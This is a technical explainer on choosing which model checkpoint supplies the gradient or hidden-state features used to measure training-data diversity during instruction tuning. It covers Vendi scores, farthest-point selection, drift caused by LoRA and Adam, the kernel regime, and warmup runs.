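# Choosing the checkpoint for measuring training-data diversity while a language model is fine-tuned

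## How a model's own view of similarity is used to measure diversity

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a suitable response. At each training step, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the example's response a little more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and θ usually denotes those weights. A run that saves a checkpoint after every pass through the data produces a series of slightly different models.

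Training costs rise with the amount of data, and large instruction collections contain a lot of repetition. Interest in small training sets grew largely out of LIMA, a 2023 project that got marked improvements from only 1,000 carefully curated examples, according to Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*. Later work tries to find such sets automatically. In *TAGCOS*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) started from a candidate pool (the full set of examples open to selection) of 1,068,549 examples drawn from 17 collections. Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, averaged 49.58 on three benchmarks after training on the whole pool, 46.79 after training on a random 5%, and 48.35 after training on the 5% that their method chose. The random subset thus scored 2.79 points below the whole pool, and their method recovered 1.56 of those points. People want such a small subset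 to be diverse because it has no room for near-duplicates.

Measuring diversity requires a way to measure how similar two examples are. One can compare their words, or the vectors that a separate embedding model produces from their text. One can also compare their effects on a language model, or the model's internal responses to them, in which case the result depends on which checkpoint of the model is used.

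### From an example to a vector

A gradient feature records how training on one example would change the weights at a given checkpoint. Its raw material is the loss ℓ(z;θ), the average over the response's tokens of the negative log probability that the model gives to each token. The gradient ∇ℓ(z;θ) lists, for every weight, how fast that loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. Suppose one step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate η, trains on example z. The loss on some other example z′ then changes by approximately

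−η ⟨∇ℓ(z′;θ), ∇ℓ(z;θ)⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. If the two gradients point the same way, a step on either example also lowers the loss on the other, and having both in the training set is partly redundant. The approximation is first-order and holds for one small step from θ.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure that several later methods follow. Raw gradients are too large to keep, since a million gradients of a seven-billion-weight model would fill about 14 petabytes at two bytes per number. *LESS* therefore restricts the gradient to the weights of a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds small trainable matrices to the model's linear layers. For Llama-2-7B, the adapter's gradient is less than 2% of the size of the model.

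An optional next step is to adjust each gradient for the optimiser. Instruction tuning normally uses Adam, which keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. Xia and colleagues replace each candidate's raw gradient with the update that Adam would make if that candidate came next, so the adjusted feature depends on these averages as well as on θ. A downloaded model usually comes without the averages, and Xia and colleagues take them from a warmup run, which briefly fine-tunes the model on a random 5% of the pool. At a given checkpoint the old m is the same for every candidate, so it adds a common component to all the adjusted features, which will tend to raise their pairwise similarities.

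Random projection then shrinks the vector from many millions of numbers to d by multiplying it by a matrix Π whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this approximately preserves inner products, up to a constant factor, with high probability, provided the same Π is used for every example. Xia and colleagues keep 8,192 dimensions, and a million vectors of that size fit in roughly 16 gigabytes.

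The last step is normalisation, which scales every vector to length one. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses have smaller gradients, because the gradient is averaged over more tokens. Plain inner products therefore favoured short examples, and performance suffered markedly. With normalised vectors, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. Normalisation also discards each vector's length, so an example that the model already handles well, and that would barely change the weights, counts as much as one that would change them a lot.

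A hidden-state feature is simpler than a gradient and takes less compute, because it needs only a single forward pass and no optimiser state. Each layer of the model produces one vector per token, so one has to choose a layer and a way to combine its vectors into one. For one of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used the last layer's vector at the last token, which is the only position that draws on the whole text in a model that reads from left to right. The usual alternative is to average over all tokens. A gradient depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the actual response, whereas a hidden state encodes the text regardless of how good the prediction was.

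### The similarity matrix, and what it leaves out

Let φᵢ(θ) be the normalised feature of candidate i at checkpoint θ. The similarity matrix K(θ) is the table of all pairwise cosines,

Kᵢⱼ(θ) = φᵢ(θ) · φⱼ(θ),

with ones on the diagonal. For a million candidates it would have a trillion entries, so methods usually work from the features and compute only the parts they need. The text of the examples stays fixed during training, but θ enters every entry of K.

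K holds the similarities among candidates, which are what a diversity measure needs, and doesn't refer to any task. Much of the literature instead measures relevance, the similarity between each candidate and a target set, which is a few examples of the task on which the model should improve. Researchers at Princeton University contrast a subset that represents the full data with one that lies closest to the target. LESS measures relevance. It scores each candidate by the cosine between its feature and the target examples' gradients and keeps the top 5%. Because it never compares candidates with one another, it would keep two copies of the same highly relevant example.

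*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that spreads its selection across the target tasks, which is easy to confuse with measuring diversity among the candidates themselves. The method builds a table with a row per candidate and a column per target example, puts the columns on a common scale, and repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves on the chosen subset's average for some target example. With Llama-3-8B and a 10% budget, it averaged 46.0 over seven benchmarks, against 44.4 for the LESS rule and 44.9 for random choice. It treats two candidates with identical rows as interchangeable, even if their gradients differ in directions absent from every target example's gradient. The choice of feature doesn't determine whether a method measures diversity either, since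 one of the paper's baselines uses hidden states and also ranks candidates by closeness to the target.

Relevance scores only loosely constrain the pairwise similarities in K. If two candidates each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same target vector, the cosine between them can be anything from 1, when they point in the same direction, down to −0.02, when they are almost at right angles. A checkpoint could therefore preserve every relevance score and still change K substantially.

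### Measures of diversity

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, summarises a similarity matrix in one number. For a subset S of m items, take the part of K(θ) that concerns S, divide it by m, and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ. These are non-negative and sum to one, and each gives the share of the subset's total variation that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

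Vendi(S;θ) = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi Score runs from 1, when all items are the same, to m, when every pair has similarity zero, and can be read as the effective number of distinct items. When the features have d dimensions and d is much smaller than m, the same eigenvalues can be computed from a d × d matrix, which keeps the score practical to compute for large sets. Friedman and Dieng relate the score to the determinant of the m × m similarity matrix, which determinantal point processes use to pick diverse subsets. The determinant is also higher for more varied sets, but it is zero if the set contains any duplicate.

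The cosine similarity between two gradients can be negative. Two examples with exactly opposite gradients have a Vendi score of 1, the same as two identical examples, because their gradients lie along a single direction. A measure based on distance would instead rate them as far apart as possible.

Farthest-point selection, one such measure, comes from the k-center problem: pick a fixed number of centres so that the largest distance from any item to its nearest centre is as small as possible. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) applied this problem to choosing images for labelling. An exact solution is hard to compute, so a greedy version starts with any item and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. Its largest distance is at most twice the best achievable. The greedy version is prone to picking outliers, because odd or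 broken examples are far from the rest, so Sener and Savarese also allow a limited number of items to go uncovered. Their method depended on a checkpoint from the start. According to *Cold PAWS* (2023), it takes distances from the last layer of a network trained on a small labelled subset, and the process can then repeat.

Cluster quotas are a coarser method. They group the features with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, and then take a set number of items from each cluster. Quotas proportional to cluster size reproduce the pool's mix, including its redundancy, whereas equal quotas take the same number of items from every cluster, whatever its size.

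A penalty on pairwise similarity is the easiest to add to an existing pipeline. If qᵢ is some score for the quality or relevance of item i, one picks the subset that maximises

Σ qᵢ − γ Σ Kᵢⱼ(θ),

where the second sum runs over the pairs inside the subset and γ sets the price of redundancy. With equal qᵢ and a fixed size, this comes down to minimising the average pairwise similarity, a quantity with known faults. Friedman and Dieng show that it loses sensitivity as diversity grows. For items spread evenly over g wholly dissimilar groups the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/g, so going from 50 groups to 100 moves it from 0.98 to 0.99, while the Vendi score doubles.

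Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They built sets of 10,000 items with controlled diversity and checked whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. They advise against using mean pairwise distance at all and recommend a graph-based entropy, with the Vendi score as runner-up. Their vectors came from simulations and sentence-embedding models, so the ranking of measures may not carry over to gradient features. They also found that swapping one semantic embedding model for another changed how well individual measures performed, including mean pairwise distance, and this finding probably does carry over.

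All of these measures take two arguments, the subset S and the checkpoint θ. A Vendi score of 40 means little unless you know which model the features came from.

### Three items, two checkpoints

Suppose the pool holds three examples, A, B and C, and the budget allows two. At an early checkpoint, the cosines are 0.9 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. At a later checkpoint, the cosines for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. A pair with cosine c has eigenvalues (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. For A and C at the early checkpoint, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.673 and the Vendi score is 1.96 out of a possible 2. At the later checkpoint, their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 1.38.

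| Pair | Cosine, early | Vendi, early | Cosine, later | Vendi, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.1 | 1.99 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 1.96 | 0.8 | 1.38 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 1.91 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The most diverse pair has changed from A and C to A and B, previously the least diverse pair. The other measures change in the same way. Farthest-point selection starting from A adds C at the early checkpoint and B at the later one. Grouping the three into two clusters and taking one from each would separate C from the other two at the early checkpoint and B at the later one. With equal quality scores, a similarity penalty picks the pair with the lowest cosine similarity, so its choice changes too. B and C is the second-best pair at both checkpoints and loses the least.

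The Vendi score of all three items together rises slightly, from 2.08 to 2.11, so someone who tracked only the diversity of the whole pool would conclude that little had changed.

### Where published methods take their features from

*G-DIG* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early example from machine translation, selects training data for relevance and then for diversity. It first keeps only the candidates whose estimated influence is helpful for every one of 256 translations that human translators had revised. It then clusters the remaining candidates by gradient, using only the last feed-forward layer and 400 projected dimensions, and samples uniformly from 512 clusters. With 1,000 Chinese–English examples, the diversity step added 1.7 points on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, but the benefit faded once the subset grew past several thousand. Clustering on embeddings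 from a separate text model did worse in almost all cases. The paper defines influence at the weights reached by the end of fine-tuning, but it doesn't specify which weights are used to compute the gradients for clustering.

In TAGCOS, Zhang and colleagues compute Adam-adjusted LoRA gradients at checkpoints from a warmup run, sort the pool into 100 clusters with proportional quotas, and choose examples from each cluster whose weighted gradients best reproduce the cluster's average. They use checkpoints from before the run converges, arguing that gradients are larger and more informative then. In their test, this gave an average score of 48.35 across three benchmarks, against 46.61 for checkpoints spread evenly over the whole run. Nearly all of that gap comes from one benchmark, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

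In the same experiments, good gradient features evidently didn't make up for a poor selection rule. A simpler selection method using these features averaged 43.01, well below random choice, and scored 38.83 on a multilingual question-answering benchmark where random choice scored 52.08. Zhang and colleagues call this baseline K-Center, but they describe clustering the items and then taking those nearest each centre, which isn't farthest-point selection.

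Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, skip the warmup run. Their measure, G-Vendi, is the Vendi score of normalised gradients projected to 1,024 dimensions. The gradients come from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, used without further training. They argue that when no target set exists, spreading the training gradients widely is a sensible way to cover unknown test examples. They tested this by drawing 300 subsets of synthetic data, training a model on each, and comparing diversity with accuracy on benchmarks unlike the training data. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for both mathematics and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For the Vendi score of text embeddings, it was 0.75 and 0.84 respectively.

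They also built two sets of mathematics problems on which the measures would disagree, one rich in reasoning patterns and the other rich in fictional personas and topics. At 10,000 examples, the model trained on the first set scored 54.8 on their relative accuracy scale, compared with 38.2 for the second. G-Vendi correctly ranked the first set higher, while the embedding score favoured the second.

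In the main experiments, Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and DeBERTa, but took the features from a selection model that was never a checkpoint of the model in training. Their result leaves open whether two checkpoints would pick the same items, because it concerns the total diversity of whole datasets, which barely changed in the three-item example. Even the totals shifted somewhat with the source of the gradients. When Jung and colleagues rescored subsets of 10,000 examples with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from another developer, the ranking correlated at 0.90 with the original one, compared with only 0.81 for the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is the original scoring model before instruction tuning.

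## Why the similarities change during fine-tuning, and how to measure the change

Instruction tuning changed how gradients from Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked the same datasets, and any fine-tuning run makes this kind of change gradually. Drift is the resulting change between two checkpoints in the similarity matrix K, or in the subset that a method picks from it. Some drift reflects what the model has learned about the examples, but some comes only from the adapter and the optimiser and carries no information about the data.

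### How fitting an example changes its gradient

At each position in a response, the model produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these logits f into probabilities p. If y is the correct token, the loss at that position is −log p_y, and the chain rule gives

∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − e_y).

Here J is the Jacobian, the table of how fast each logit changes with each weight, and e_y is a vector with a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. The difference r = p − e_y is the output error, which *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) calls the output derivative. The gradient for a whole response is the average of these products over its positions.

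For two positions with errors r and r′, the inner product of the gradients is rᵀ(JJ′ᵀ)r′. The matrix JJ′ᵀ describes how a weight change made for one position affects the logits at the other, and the errors determine how much each logit contributes. Training shrinks the errors, so it can change K even if every Jacobian stays fixed.

Normalisation removes part of this effect. If a response has a single token and only two tokens are plausible there, the error is always (1 − p_y) times the same vector. Learning then shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so the normalised feature stays the same. The gradient of a longer response combines many positions, and their relative contributions change because the model learns some tokens sooner than others.

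Suppose each response consists of one formatting token and one content token, again with two plausible choices at each. Examples P and Q use the same format but need different skills, while P and R need the same skill but use different formats. Let a and b be the sizes of the errors on the formatting and content tokens, and assume that the gradients for different formats and skills are perpendicular and equally long per unit of error. The cosine between P and Q is a²/(a² + b²), and the cosine between P and R is b²/(a² + b²). If a pretrained model gives the correct formatting token a probability of 0.1 and the correct content token a probability of 0.4, then a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. After a short run, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.5, giving a = 0.1 and b = 0.5.

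| Pair | What they share | Cosine before training | Cosine after a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | format | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| P and R | skill | 0.31 | 0.96 |

The closest match to P is now R instead of Q, although the Jacobians did not change. A diversity method would spread its choices over formats at the early checkpoint and over skills at the later one. Real responses are more complicated, but such reversals seem most likely near the start of fine-tuning, when a model that has only continued text is learning the expected form of an answer.

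Late in a run, once the model has nearly fitted an example, the example's remaining gradient comes from the tokens the model still gets wrong, such as arbitrary wording, rare names or mistakes in the data. Normalisation scales this remainder back up to full length, so late features may group examples by what is hard to predict in them. The effect is strongest for examples the run has already trained on. A similarity matrix that covers both trained and untrained candidates therefore partly reflects which of them the run happened to use.

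In a small experiment in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025), Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues found that a data selection can go out of date after one training step even when the model's Jacobian is constant. They fitted a linear regression to 256 small photographs mixed with 256 synthetic samples, and solved for the sample weights that would most reduce the loss on a separate target set after one step. The sample weights were useless after that step. In linear regression, the derivative of the output with respect to the model's parameters is the input, which never changes, so the sample weights went out of date entirely because the prediction errors changed. When they required the sample weights to be non-negative and penalised extreme values, the weights stayed useful throughout training. The experiment measured the samples' relevance to a target set,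 not the similarity among candidate samples.

In a language model the Jacobian moves as well. If the weights shift by a small amount Δ, the gradient of an example changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. At a single position,

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ rₖ∇²fₖ.

The term with J on both sides comes from the changing error, and the sum over logits comes from the changing Jacobian. That sum is zero when the errors are zero or when the logits depend linearly on the weights. Every example has its own Hessian, so the same step turns different gradients by different amounts, and larger steps turn them further.

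### Changes that come from the adapter and the optimiser

LoRA's trainable matrices, B and A, turn a weight matrix W into W + BA. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the adapter's gradients are

∇_B = GAᵀ and ∇_A = BᵀG.

Standard initialisation fills A with random numbers and sets B to zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first. This makes ∇_A zero for every example at step 0, so roughly half of the gradient feature is empty. The other half, GAᵀ, is still usable. Malladi and colleagues point out that it is a random projection of G, and prove that with a large enough adapter it approximately preserves inner products between examples.

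One training step makes B non-zero, which gives A a non-zero gradient. This gradient contains only the part of G that lies in directions B has already learned. B learned them from whichever examples came first in the run, so the features begin to depend on the warmup sample. They also can no longer be compared entry by entry with features from step 0. If the A half grows as long as the B half while the B half stays the same, the cosine between an example's old and new gradients is 1/√2, or 0.71. With raw gradients, the A half stays small for as long as B does, but Adam's division by √v brings it close to full weight much sooner.

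Adam adds drift of its own. Up to constants, the adjusted feature of a candidate with gradient g is

(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)/√v,

and β₁ is usually 0.9, so the running average m has nine times the weight of the candidate's own gradient. Take two candidates whose gradients have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to m, and ignore v. If m has length 0.1, the cosine between their adjusted features is 0.45. If m shrinks to 0.05 as training settles, the cosine drops to 0.17, although neither candidate's gradient has changed. Nikdan and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each gradient with a factor based on v and keeping m in a separate term. The same separation makes sense for anyone who wants to compare candidates with one another.

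The other average, v, forms slowly. Its decay rate β₂ is typically 0.995 or 0.999, and at 0.999 an old gradient continues to affect v for about a thousand steps. Nikdan and colleagues treat v as fixed after a warmup, which is reasonable for a single further step. But after a 150-step warmup with β₂ = 0.999, v is close to a plain average over all 150 steps, including the unstable early ones.

Before its running averages have formed, Adam behaves much like an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Xia and colleagues tested using only the signs for relevance selection. The average score across three benchmarks was 47.8 with signs, 49.7 with plain gradients and 50.5 with the full Adam adjustment, compared with 46.0 for random choice. Plain gradients scored only 0.8 points below the full adjustment and need no optimiser state. They are also better for measuring drift, because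 the optimiser's averages can't then cause any of the measured change.

### The kernel regime

In the kernel regime, the Jacobian stays nearly fixed throughout training. The idea goes back to a 2018 result by Jacot and colleagues on the neural tangent kernel, which for a model with a single output f is

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x;θ), ∇f(x′;θ)⟩.

Like K, the neural tangent kernel is a table of similarities between examples, but it is computed from gradients of the network's output instead of gradients of the loss. Jacot and colleagues proved that gradient descent leaves this table unchanged in an infinitely wide network that starts from suitably scaled random weights.

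Ordinary networks trained from scratch don't behave this way. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning*, tracked the kernel in image classifiers and found that it changed rapidly during the first few passes through the data and more steadily after that. Fine-tuning might change the kernel less because the model starts out competent. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) relies on this possibility when it estimates the value of training examples from a Jacobian computed once, at the pretrained weights, instead of actually fine-tuning the model.

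Malladi and colleagues worked out when this is justified. They define fine-tuning as showing kernel behaviour if a first-order approximation predicts how the outputs change and the gradient of the output stays close to its value before fine-tuning. They proved that both conditions hold in very wide pretrained networks when a suitable prompt lets the model nearly solve the task before fine-tuning. The output errors then start small, so the weights need to change very little.

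They tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in masked words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. A classifier built from the kernel at the pretrained weights consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of those also showed kernel behaviour. On some tasks, adding a prompt narrowed the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning from as much as 16 points to only 3.

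These experiments compare similarities among examples, which is what measuring diversity requires, but their standard for a stable kernel is loose. A task passed if the average relative distance between the kernels before and after training was below 2. If relative distance means the change divided by the original size, a kernel whose similarities all fell to zero would have a distance of 1 and still pass. Nearly all the tasks passed, including some that failed the other criteria. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation and ask readers to look at the underlying numbers. The tasks also had single-word answers, whereas instruction tuning trains on long responses and far more data.

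LESS explains in an appendix that the gradient features it uses to select data can change substantially even while the model is in the kernel regime. This can happen with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, because the features are gradients of the loss and so include the output error. The formats-and-skills example above is such a case, because its Jacobians stay constant. Most kernel theory assumes a squared-error loss, so its results are harder to apply to cross-entropy.

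Xia and colleagues conclude that gradient features change a lot at the start of instruction tuning and little in the middle and late phases. They infer this from how well models perform after training on data chosen with and without warmup checkpoints. This evidence is indirect, and it concerns the data's relevance to a target rather than its diversity.

Nobody is likely to check the kernel itself for instruction tuning, because it needs a separate gradient for every logit at every position. For 1,000 examples with 200 response tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000, that makes 6.4 billion gradients, compared with 1,000 loss gradients, one per example. Selection methods use the loss gradients, so it makes sense to track those instead.

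### Drift in hidden states

Hidden states can change for fewer reasons, because computing them doesn't involve the output error or the optimiser's state. A new LoRA adapter has no effect at step 0, so the hidden states at that step are exactly those of the pretrained model.

A layer's hidden state depends only on the weights at that layer and below. Each transformer layer also adds its output to what it receives, so a change in an early layer reaches every layer above it. Other things being equal, hidden states should therefore drift more in higher layers during fine-tuning.

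*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) found roughly this pattern in BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. One of its methods compares the pairwise similarities among sentences before and after fine-tuning, which tests K directly. Fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers, but the depth of the change varied by task, and training on grammatical parsing changed most of the model. Representations changed less for sentences unlike the training data.

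BERT is much smaller than current models, and the tasks it was fine-tuned on were narrower than instruction tuning, so change may begin at a different depth in current models. The result is still a reason to be cautious about last-layer features, which are a common choice, because drift is likely to be greatest in the last layer. It also suggests that drift is uneven across a mixed pool. If the run trains mostly on mathematics, the similarities among mathematics problems may change substantially while those among recipes barely change.

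### Measures of drift

Let s and t be two checkpoints, and let φᵢ(s) and φᵢ(t) be the normalised features of candidate i at each. The simplest measure of drift compares every example with its own earlier self:

cᵢ = φᵢ(s) · φᵢ(t),

usually averaged over examples. It never compares two candidates, so it says little about K. If two examples each keep a cosine of 0.95 with their old gradients, each has turned by about 18 degrees, and the angle between them can change by up to 36. A pair that started with a cosine of 0.5 could end up anywhere from −0.11 to 0.92. Even at 0.99, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.72. The opposite error is possible too. If all the gradients turn together, every cᵢ can fall to zero while K stays exactly the same.

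One can instead compare the matrices themselves, by taking the correlation between the entries Kᵢⱼ(s) and Kᵢⱼ(t) over all pairs with i < j. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a close relative:

CKA = ⟨K̃(s), K̃(t)⟩ / (‖K̃(s)‖ ‖K̃(t)‖).

Here K̃ is the similarity matrix computed after subtracting the mean feature from every candidate's feature. The brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean removes any component that all the features share, such as Adam's m or the average hidden state.

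Nearest-neighbour overlap looks at close pairs only. If Nᵢ(s) is the set of the k candidates closest to i at checkpoint s, the overlap is the average over i of

|Nᵢ(s) ∩ Nᵢ(t)| / k.

By chance it would be about k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 candidates.

For methods with cluster quotas, the adjusted Rand index measures how closely the clusterings from two checkpoints agree. It takes the share of example pairs that both clusterings group together or both separate, and rescales it so that random groupings average zero and identical ones score one. K-means starts from random centres and can give different clusters on identical features, so the comparison also needs a few repeat runs at a single checkpoint to show how much disagreement the random starts cause.

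Subset overlap measures the outcome that people usually care about. If S(s) and S(t) are the subsets that the same method picks at the two checkpoints, and S(t) is the reference, it is

|S(s) ∩ S(t)| / |S(t)|.

Two random 5% subsets already overlap by 5%. Low overlap isn't necessarily a loss of diversity, since replacing every item with a near-duplicate brings it to zero and leaves the subset just as varied. It helps to score the old subset with the new features as well:

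Vendi(S(s); t) / Vendi(S(t); t).

In the earlier three-item example, the early choice of A and C shares one item with the later choice of A and B, so the overlap is 50%. At the later checkpoint, the early choice has a Vendi score of 1.38 and the later choice has 1.99, so the early choice retains 69% of the diversity available there.

### Comparing features from different runs

Comparing an example's old and new vectors is meaningful only if each entry refers to the same thing at both checkpoints. Within one run, using the same random projection at every checkpoint ensures this. Projecting the same gradients with two independent random matrices would make the two vectors for each example almost perpendicular, so the model would seem to have changed drastically even though it hadn't changed at all.

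The pairwise similarities survive such a change. If an orthogonal matrix R rotates every feature, then

(Rφᵢ) · (Rφⱼ) = φᵢ · φⱼ,

and K is unaffected. A random projection only approximates this. For perpendicular gradients, the projected cosine scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.011 at 8,192 dimensions and 0.031 at 1,024. Two warmup runs that start from different random adapters also produce vectors in unrelated coordinates, but their similarity matrices have the same rows and columns, one for each candidate, and can be compared directly. So can matrices from models of different sizes.

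| Measure | Works across different adapters or projections | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the example's own earlier gradient | No | Ignores how candidates move relative to each other |
| Correlation of similarity matrices | Yes | Hides changes among rare close pairs |
| CKA | Yes | Large groups dominate and small ones hardly count |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes | Ignores changes between distant candidates |
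| Adjusted Rand index | Yes | Ignores changes inside a cluster |
| Subset overlap | Yes | Treats a swap of near-duplicates as a loss |

Matrices from two warmup runs are comparable, but they will differ somewhat even at the same step, because the runs see different examples in a different order and their adapters add approximation error. Unlike a rotation, Adam's division by √v stretches some directions and shrinks others, which changes the angles between candidates and therefore K.

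### Why a high correlation is not enough

Correlation, a common summary of the agreement between two sets of scores, can be high even when the scores select different examples, because selection depends only on the top of the ranking, where small differences matter most. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.98 (a rank correlation of just under 0.98), they share only about 86% of their top tenth. The expected overlap shrinks as the selection budget gets smaller.

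| Correlation between the scores | Shared part of top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 69% | 64% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 74% | 67% |
| 0.98 | 86% | 84% | 79% |

With a pool of a million examples and a 5% budget, about 8,000 of the 50,000 chosen examples change even when the correlation is 0.98. Many of these will have scores close to the cut-off, so replacing them may do no harm.

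The calculation applies to methods that give each candidate one score and keep the highest-scoring ones, as relevance methods do. Diversity methods can be more sensitive. In farthest-point selection, each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so one different early pick can change all the later ones.

Correlating whole similarity matrices can also miss changes among near-duplicates, because close pairs are rare. For example, suppose 1,000 candidates form 500 pairs of near-duplicates. If every pair drifts apart while all other similarities stay the same, only 500 of the 499,500 entries change, and the rank correlation between the matrices is still about 0.998. Yet almost every candidate now has a different nearest neighbour, and a method that previously kept one example from each pair might now keep both.

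### A direct measurement on Llama-2-7B

Nikdan and colleagues measured how gradient directions change during instruction tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for two epochs on 10,000 random examples from Tulu V2, an instruction dataset of about 5.8 million examples, and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. At each checkpoint, including the model before fine-tuning and the final one, they computed gradients for 1,000 held-out Tulu V2 examples and for examples from BBH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks. They projected the gradients to 8,192 dimensions and averaged the cosine similarity between checkpoints.

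Gradient directions could change substantially in the early steps but then settled quickly. Nikdan and colleagues made the same comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They conclude that a short warmup before computing features is necessary and sufficient. They mention LoRA only as a way to reduce the resources the warmup needs, so the early change probably isn't a side effect of an adapter matrix that starts at zero.

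The study compares each example only with itself at different points in training, so it measures neither relevance nor diversity. If the examples' directions are stable, the similarities between them are more likely to be stable too. But as the angles above show, the similarity of an individual pair can still change a lot when the average cosine is well over 0.9. The average can also be high while a minority of examples keep changing direction. And because the examples were held out, the results don't cover candidates that the model has trained on, whose errors shrink most.

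The length and learning-rate schedule of the run matter too. In their main experiments, Nikdan and colleagues use batches of 128 and a linear schedule. With those settings this run would last about 156 steps, and if the rate falls steadily to zero, the learning rates in the second half add up to only a quarter of the total. Late gradients may have been stable partly because the weights had almost stopped changing. In a longer run, or one with a constant rate, the gradients could keep changing. Nikdan and colleagues expect gradients to shift enough during pretraining, which is much longer, that data would need to be selected repeatedly.

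The saved gradients from such a study, about 16 megabytes per checkpoint, would be enough to measure K as well. But a random sample would miss most near-duplicates. If every example in a pool of a million has one close partner, a random 1,000 will contain an average of only 0.5 such pairs. A better sample combines a few hundred random examples with the nearest neighbours of each from the whole pool, found using features from one checkpoint. Pairs selected because they looked close at that checkpoint will tend to look less close at any other, partly because of projection noise. Projecting the gradients from the checkpoint used for selection again with a new random matrix shows how much of the apparent drift is due to that noise.

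## Starting from the pretrained model, a chat model or a short warmup run

The best features for choosing training data would come from the checkpoints of the final run, since those are the models that the examples will change. But those checkpoints don't exist yet, because the final run can't start until its data is chosen.

Write Train(S) for the weights after fine-tuning on a subset S, and Select(θ) for the subset that a method picks with features from weights θ. Ideally, the method would pick the same subset again from the model that the subset produced:

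S = Select(Train(S)).

Xia and colleagues call this problem circular. They point out that Adam makes it worse because its running averages also depend on the training run. Diversity methods have the same problem as relevance methods.

Repeatedly selecting data and training on it requires a training run per round, and the selection may never settle. In the earlier example of formats and skills, the pretrained model's features group examples by format, so a diversity method picks many formats and perhaps few skills. A model trained on that subset handles every format, so its features group examples by skill, and the method now picks many skills in perhaps a single format. A model trained on this second subset still gets the other formats wrong, so the method picks the first subset again.

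The pretrained model is the only checkpoint of the final run that exists before the run starts. The alternatives are to use an existing fine-tuned model, such as a chat model, or to train one on unselected data.

### The warmup run in practice

A warmup run replaces Train(S) with Train(R), where R is a random sample of the candidate pool. LESS trains a LoRA adapter for four epochs on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, or roughly 13,500. It saves the weights and Adam's averages after each epoch, then computes features for the whole pool at all four checkpoints. With batches of 128, the warmup lasts about 420 steps.

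If a warmup run samples a fixed percentage of the pool and trains for a fixed number of epochs, a larger pool means more examples and more steps. For the Tulu V2 collection of 5.8 million examples, 5% would be 290,000, yet Nikdan and colleagues saw gradient directions settle within a run on 10,000 examples from the collection. The number of steps is probably a better guide than the percentage.

A random sample also has roughly the same mix of data as the pool. In the LESS pool, two large collections (FLAN V2 and a set of worked reasoning examples) supply 74% of the data, while Dolly, a smaller set of human-written instructions, supplies under 6%. The warmup model trains on only about 750 Dolly examples, so its features for that kind of data may stay closer to those of the pretrained model. If the final subset will be much more balanced than the pool, a balanced warmup sample might approximate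 the final run better. This is a guess, but testing it would take little compute.

The model also sees each warmup example four times over four epochs, which can set those examples apart from the rest of the pool in the similarity matrix. A simple check is to count the warmup examples in the selected subset. If the warmup didn't affect their chances of selection, a warmup sample of 5% of the pool should make up about 5% of the subset.

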